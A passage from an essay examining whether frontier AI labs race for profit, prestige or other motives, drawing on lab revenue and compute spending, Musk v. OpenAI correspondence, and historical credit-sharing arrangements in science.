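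Gowers's point also makes it harder to blame the race entirely on companies. If many mathematicians care most about solving problems, they had their own reasons to admire whoever solved one first long before AI companies took an interest. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, went further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He pointed out that universities had spent decades rewarding people for the number of results they published, and thought it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them. He wrote that the medallists could have used their influence to propose a different reward system but had not.

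Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, wrote in the same publication that AI disrupts a system that gives "prizes and prestige" to the first person to solve a difficult problem, and he expected those rewards to lose their value anyway. He compared this with finding longitude at sea, which once brought great rewards and which any phone can now do. If famous problems turn out to be easy for machines, he argued, that is a discovery rather than a loss. Nguyen's employer benefits if people accept this view, but that doesn't make his argument wrong.

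If Nguyen is right, races of this kind may not last. Newspapers around the world covered one proof about fluids in September, but nobody could give the same attention to each of the hundreds of papers that OpenAI published on one day in October. In the short run, this gives labs a reason to hurry, because few problems are as famous as the Riemann hypothesis and only one lab can be the first to solve each. Once those are solved, another theorem may bring a lab so little prestige that it has no reason to rush the announcement.

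## How much of the race would remain without profit

OpenAI spent millions of dollars on its Navier–Stokes proof, but it used a model and data centres that had cost far more. Mathematical fame might be worth the millions spent on the proof to a lab. Whether labs would still race to build the models if nobody expected a profit is easier to judge for each part of the work separately, because different people make the decisions about each part.

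### Four parts of the work

The pace of frontier AI depends on how hard researchers work, which problems a lab chooses, when it releases its models and who pays for computing power. A motive is a limiting factor in one of these if removing it would slow progress there and no other motive would make up the difference.

| Part of the work | Who mostly decides | Motive that limits it |
|---|---|---|
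| Researchers' effort | Researchers | Probably none, since several would do |
| Choice of problem | Lab leaders, and researchers on small projects | Staying at the frontier, for whatever reason |
| Date of release | Executives | Profit for products, prestige for scientific results |
| Paying for compute | Executives, investors and suppliers | Expected profit, unless a state pays |

People will put a lot of effort into AI without any prospect of profit. In 2022 more than 1,000 researchers, many of them volunteers, built a language model called BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM was slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3, released two years earlier, but generally performed worse. The project had no trouble finding people, but volunteers can't easily replace full-time engineers.

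Prestige seems to influence a lab's main choice of problem less than the theorem races might suggest. OpenAI's chief scientist wrote in the essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company could make its models better at mathematical research but did not prioritise this. He considered it more urgent to automate AI research, including research on alignment (getting AI systems to act by human standards). Similarly, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's stock-market prospectus, reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals otherwise. Leaders might choose to automate AI research for profit, prestige or mission, since all three require them to stay at the frontier.

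Companies have a strong commercial reason to release models quickly. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, found that models no more than six months old bring in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. That revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so these models were earning roughly $4.5 billion a month. A lab that released a model a month late would lose only part of that, because customers could keep using the old one, but even a tenth would be $450 million. Prestige has more influence on when a lab announces a theorem, which brings in little money directly.

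### Who pays for the computing

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. OpenAI's spending has been tripling each year.

The cost of one training run understates these sums. Sam Altman said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million to train, but researchers run many experiments before the final run. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reported that most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and less than a third went to serving customers.

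Customers already pay for much of this research. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year and had an operating profit of $1.62 billion, before staff shares and some other costs, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A non-profit organisation could charge the same prices and spend the surplus on more research, so removing profit would not mean removing revenue. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion from investors and still has $131 billion.

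These figures understate the importance of outside investors, because Anthropic's suppliers have also invested heavily. The company has mostly rented its computing power from partners, who paid for the chips and other equipment because they expected to profit from the rent. Tully counts $630 billion in contracts for future capacity. Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of that, or $441 billion, which is more than six years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Few suppliers would sign such contracts with a customer that had no prospect of raising more money.

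OpenAI depends more directly on investors. Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Its operating loss was more than $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so customers covered less than half of its costs. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives a higher quarterly loss of $13.5 billion, citing the *Financial Times*. The lower figure may leave out some costs.

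The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that OpenAI was on track to burn another $40 billion in cash in 2027. Its sales may not close the gap soon, since they were running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months earlier (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). Without investors who expect a profit, a state or donors would have to cover the difference.

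The table compares Anthropic's recent computing bill of about $40 billion a year with some sums that donors and governments have spent. Amounts for the two historical projects are in today's money.

| Source of money | Approximate amount | How long it would pay for Anthropic's computing |
|---|---|---|
| A 2025 award for open AI models, led by the non-profit institute Ai2 | $152 million | A day and a half |
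| One year's budget of the US National Science Foundation | $9 billion | 12 weeks |
| One year's spending by the Gates Foundation | $9 billion | 12 weeks |
| The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs | $35 billion | 10 months |
| The Apollo programme, which put people on the Moon | Over $300 billion | More than 7 years |

Donors could hardly pay for one frontier lab at this rate, but a large state could pay for several. The US government paid for the Manhattan Project and Apollo without expecting a profit, and Apollo was largely a race for national prestige. But NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first landing, so rivalry doesn't guarantee that a state will keep paying.

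### What labs achieve without seeking profit

Suppose a leading lab's computing budget quadruples every year. A lab with a tenth of that budget can then spend what the leader spent about 1.7 years earlier (log 10 / log 4). A lab with a hundredth is about 3.3 years behind.

Ai2 has done better than this calculation predicts. It estimated that the computing to train its largest Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, cost about $2.75 million. Leading companies were spending at least a hundred times as much on a large training run. But on the AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American school students, the model scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 had just over a year before. Ai2 also published the training data and code, which gave its researchers far more chance to get credit for their work than most company researchers have.

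The comparison makes non-profit research look stronger than it would be on its own. Ai2 trained the model partly on reasoning examples generated by Chinese companies' models. It also used methods that commercial labs had published and chips that exist largely because companies buy so many of them. A single mathematics contest also favours small models that specialise in such problems.

There is also a bias in the other direction. Companies outbid universities for chips and hire away many of their best researchers. If nobody expected a profit from AI, universities would keep more of these people and could buy chips more cheaply. We therefore can't infer from the present gap between commercial and non-profit labs how fast a field without commercial labs would move. DeepSeek doesn't solve this problem, because profits from its founder's hedge fund paid for its early models.

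### Evidence that leaders want to be first

Anthropic's founders could sacrifice some profit to be first. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, that will carry 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters but no right to profits. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance shareholders' interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders could equally use their control to slow down, so the arrangement is weak evidence of which they want.

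Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a rival, xAI, said in June 2025 that he had held back from AI because of its dangers, then realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not". *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as preferring to be a participant rather than a spectator. The journalist Andrew Marantz, in a passage quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching programme at the University of Texas at Austin, reported that Musk had also said he might as well try to build very advanced AI first. Marantz's own interpretation was that people who help to build something they fear may be motivated by ambition, since holding back is "no way to get into the history books", which is a motive of prestige rather than profit.

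Two remarks by famous scientists seem to support the same view. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it and argue about its use afterwards. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, who worried that governments would misuse AI, told *The New Yorker* that he continued his research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

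Both remarks are better evidence of curiosity than of a desire for credit. Oppenheimer's staff worked in secret, and a technically sweet solution would have pleased them even if the public never heard of it. Hinton published his work, so discovery brought him both knowledge and recognition, but he mentioned only the knowledge. Ethics Unwrapped adds that researchers who paused might fear being scooped by a rival, and suggests that the prestige of winning "might be overwhelming". That is a reasonable guess about researchers in general, but neither Oppenheimer nor Hinton said it.

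### What the Musk v. OpenAI documents reveal

In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its non-profit mission. The case made public many of the founders' private messages, which are better evidence of motive than interviews because the founders were writing to each other.

The role of scientific credit is clearest in recruiting. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that OpenAI could share less of its science as it got closer to building powerful AI. He thought sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, and possibly the medium term, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The founders evidently believed that the chance to publish would attract researchers, and they planned to offer it for as long as it helped.

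The leaders wrote more about control and money when they discussed their own positions. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, told Musk that his proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control" over the AI they hoped to build. In the same email they told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him. A person may want that title for prestige, but also for the power that comes with it. That year Brockman asked himself in a private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

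These documents probably understate the founders' interest in scientific credit. Lawyers chose them for a dispute about who controlled OpenAI and who profited from it, so messages about authorship or prizes were mostly irrelevant. But a fear that Google DeepMind would win also recurs in the emails. Musk wrote in 2016 that its lead was causing him extreme mental stress because of what its victory would mean for the world. His concern seems to have gone beyond credit, since a scientist worried only about credit would have minded losing to any competitor.

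In December 2018, Musk wrote that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough to keep OpenAI relevant beside Google. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he told the others. OpenAI created a profit-making subsidiary the following year because its founders, though already ambitious, needed more money for computers.

### Would other motives be enough?

Pachocki similarly attributes progress in general mainly to increasing computing power, and regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way by people with access to large computers. If he is right, a brilliant researcher who wants fame but can't get chips will contribute much less than one at a rich lab. Pachocki has a stake in this view, since it helps justify OpenAI's spending. But DeepSeek's founder has also treated computing power as essential, despite his company's reputation for getting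 good results with less of it.

Researchers at a rich lab have several reasons to work hard that don't require a race for credit. *Making Sense of the Death Race* describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who expects AI to destroy the world whether or not they take part. By staying, they get a large salary and, if everyone survives, perhaps power and fame for being on the winning team. The essay gives this cynical explanation some weight but treats it as overdone. It gives more weight to a culture that treats extreme risks as normal, to excessive optimism, and to people repeating warnings without really believing them.

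National rivalry could also replace profit as a motive, especially for a government. In September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the country could not pause AI development because China wouldn't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulled ahead, Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A government that believes this may pay for frontier AI even if companies no longer expect to make money from it. But the same essay on the "death race" points out that researchers didn't cite China when they founded OpenAI, so rivalry with China can't explain why that company entered the race, though it can keep the race going now.

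The people closest to the race disagree more about whether one lab can leave it than about whether it exists. In an essay on 6 September, Pachocki wrote that racing forward "at all costs seems absurd" once people understand the stakes. He thought no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. But he also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards self-improving AI because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof two days after the essay.

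That same day, Jacob Coxon announced he was resigning from Anthropic. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. He said both companies cared more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety, and accused them of "gambling with our lives", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but said he believed the company was trying its best.

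Coxon's account is good evidence that the companies feel they are in a race, but it doesn't show what they hope to win. Beating a rival could bring recognition, customers, a higher share price or more influence over how the world uses AI. Pachocki mentions influence, but an executive who wanted glory could give the same explanation.

A joint slowdown would be a better test. A lab leader who wants only a good outcome should accept one even if it means losing first place, while a leader who wants the glory of finishing first would resist any agreement that let rivals catch up. Dario Amodei has called for coordination to pace frontier development, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs disclose how they allocate computing power and how much AI research is done by AI. But Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling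 out slowing down alone. OpenAI's position is harder to interpret. Axios noted that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, told followers the company had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. OpenAI says it is developing safeguards that governments don't yet require.

Profit is much harder to replace as a source of computing power than as a reason for researchers to work. If many other motives would keep researchers working, then they don't need prestige to continue, or more pay than they can live on.

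### "Somebody else would have done it"

In 2023, after leaving Google to speak about the dangers of AI, Hinton told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. Merton's theory of multiple discovery suggests that this is true, though it might have happened much later.

In the earlier example, each team has a 10% chance of success a year. If one of ten such teams gives up, the average wait rises from about 1.54 years to 1.63, a delay of five weeks. If one of only two teams gives up, the wait rises from 5.3 years to ten. The excuse is therefore fairly good for an engineer in today's crowded field, but much weaker for Hinton in the early 2000s, when few people were working on neural networks.

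If all ten teams lost a shared motive, such as a desire for credit, and this halved each team's chance of success to 5% a year, the average wait would rise from 1.54 years to 2.49, a delay of eleven and a half months. Yet any one researcher's ambition would bring the result forward by only a few weeks.

The excuse also assumes that other people won't change their behaviour. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. They considered the race inevitable, but by joining it they gave Google another competitor and a reason to hurry.

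People who leave can also influence others. Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. If his resignation persuades others to demand a slowdown, its effect could be much larger than the loss of one researcher's work. It could also be smaller if Anthropic replaces him with someone less worried about safety.

### Ways to weaken a race for credit

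Agreed release dates can stop rivals from rushing at the end. In June 2000 the public Human Genome Project and the company Celera announced their drafts of the human genome together at the White House, and they published their papers in the same week the following February. The agreement let both sides claim success. But the public project had already moved its target date earlier after Celera entered the race in 1998, so the joint announcement came too late to prevent most of the rush. At the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI and the organisers disagreed about which date the company had promised to respect. Labs would need to agree on a date in writing before any of them had a result.

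Journals can also share credit between teams that finish at nearly the same time. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has considered papers that confirm or extend a result published up to six months earlier, rather than rejecting them as too late. This should help, because Hill and Stein found that second-placed teams lost citations mostly because of which journals accepted their papers. The policy can't do much for a company that wants newspapers to report its model as the first to solve a famous problem.

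An arrangement to share credit may not stop a rival from speeding up publication. In 1858 Charles Darwin learned that Alfred Russel Wallace had independently reached the idea of natural selection. Friends arranged for the Linnean Society to hear both men's work on the same day. Darwin had delayed a full account for about twenty years, but he published *On the Origin of Species* the next year.

Another approach is to give researchers more credit for careful work. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS began asking authors for their code in 2019. Joelle Pineau and colleagues reported that the share of accepted papers with code rose from less than half to nearly three quarters in a year. Authors still competed to publish first, but readers could check the results more easily. Prizes and senior jobs for people who find errors in famous results might draw some ambitious researchers away from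 the race.

Rewards for some safety work could speed up commercial AI. Pachocki points out that training AI from human feedback, an important alignment method, was also key to building the first AI assistants. Prizes for testing models, finding dangerous behaviour or verifying other labs' claims would carry less of this risk, although developers can use those results to improve their models too.

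Employers and funders can also limit how many papers they count. Since 2010 the German Research Foundation has restricted the number of publications that applicants can list, so that reviewers look at quality. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has limited authors to five submissions each for 2027.

Research on the opposite policy suggests that counting papers affects what researchers publish. Linda Butler found that after Australia began to fund universities partly according to their number of publications, output rose fastest in lower-impact journals. Peter van den Besselaar and colleagues later disputed her conclusion and found that the impact of Australian research had improved. Limits on counted papers would affect universities much more than frontier labs, which don't usually need long publication lists to raise money.

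### What a cut in profits would change

None of these measures depends on profit, and a tax on AI profits wouldn't replace them. Mathematicians would still admire whoever proved a famous conjecture, and AI researchers would still notice whose model ranked first. Some researchers might even care more about recognition if their shares became worthless, because they would have fewer other rewards for their work.

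Researchers would, however, have fewer new chips. If a lab's spending on computing would otherwise have quadrupled each year, freezing it would leave the lab with a quarter of the expected budget after one year and a sixteenth after two. Researchers could compete to use the existing machines more efficiently, but if Pachocki is right that better algorithms tend to come from access to more computing power, they could recover only part of the lost progress.

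The effect would take time to appear. Anthropic has to pay for most of the computing capacity it has ordered whether or not it uses it, so it would have good reason to keep its researchers using it. Companies that had bought chips would keep running them or renting them out as long as the income covered electricity and upkeep. For a few years, researchers who wanted to be first could keep racing on computers that investors had funded in the hope of profit. After that, they would need customers or a government to pay for new ones.
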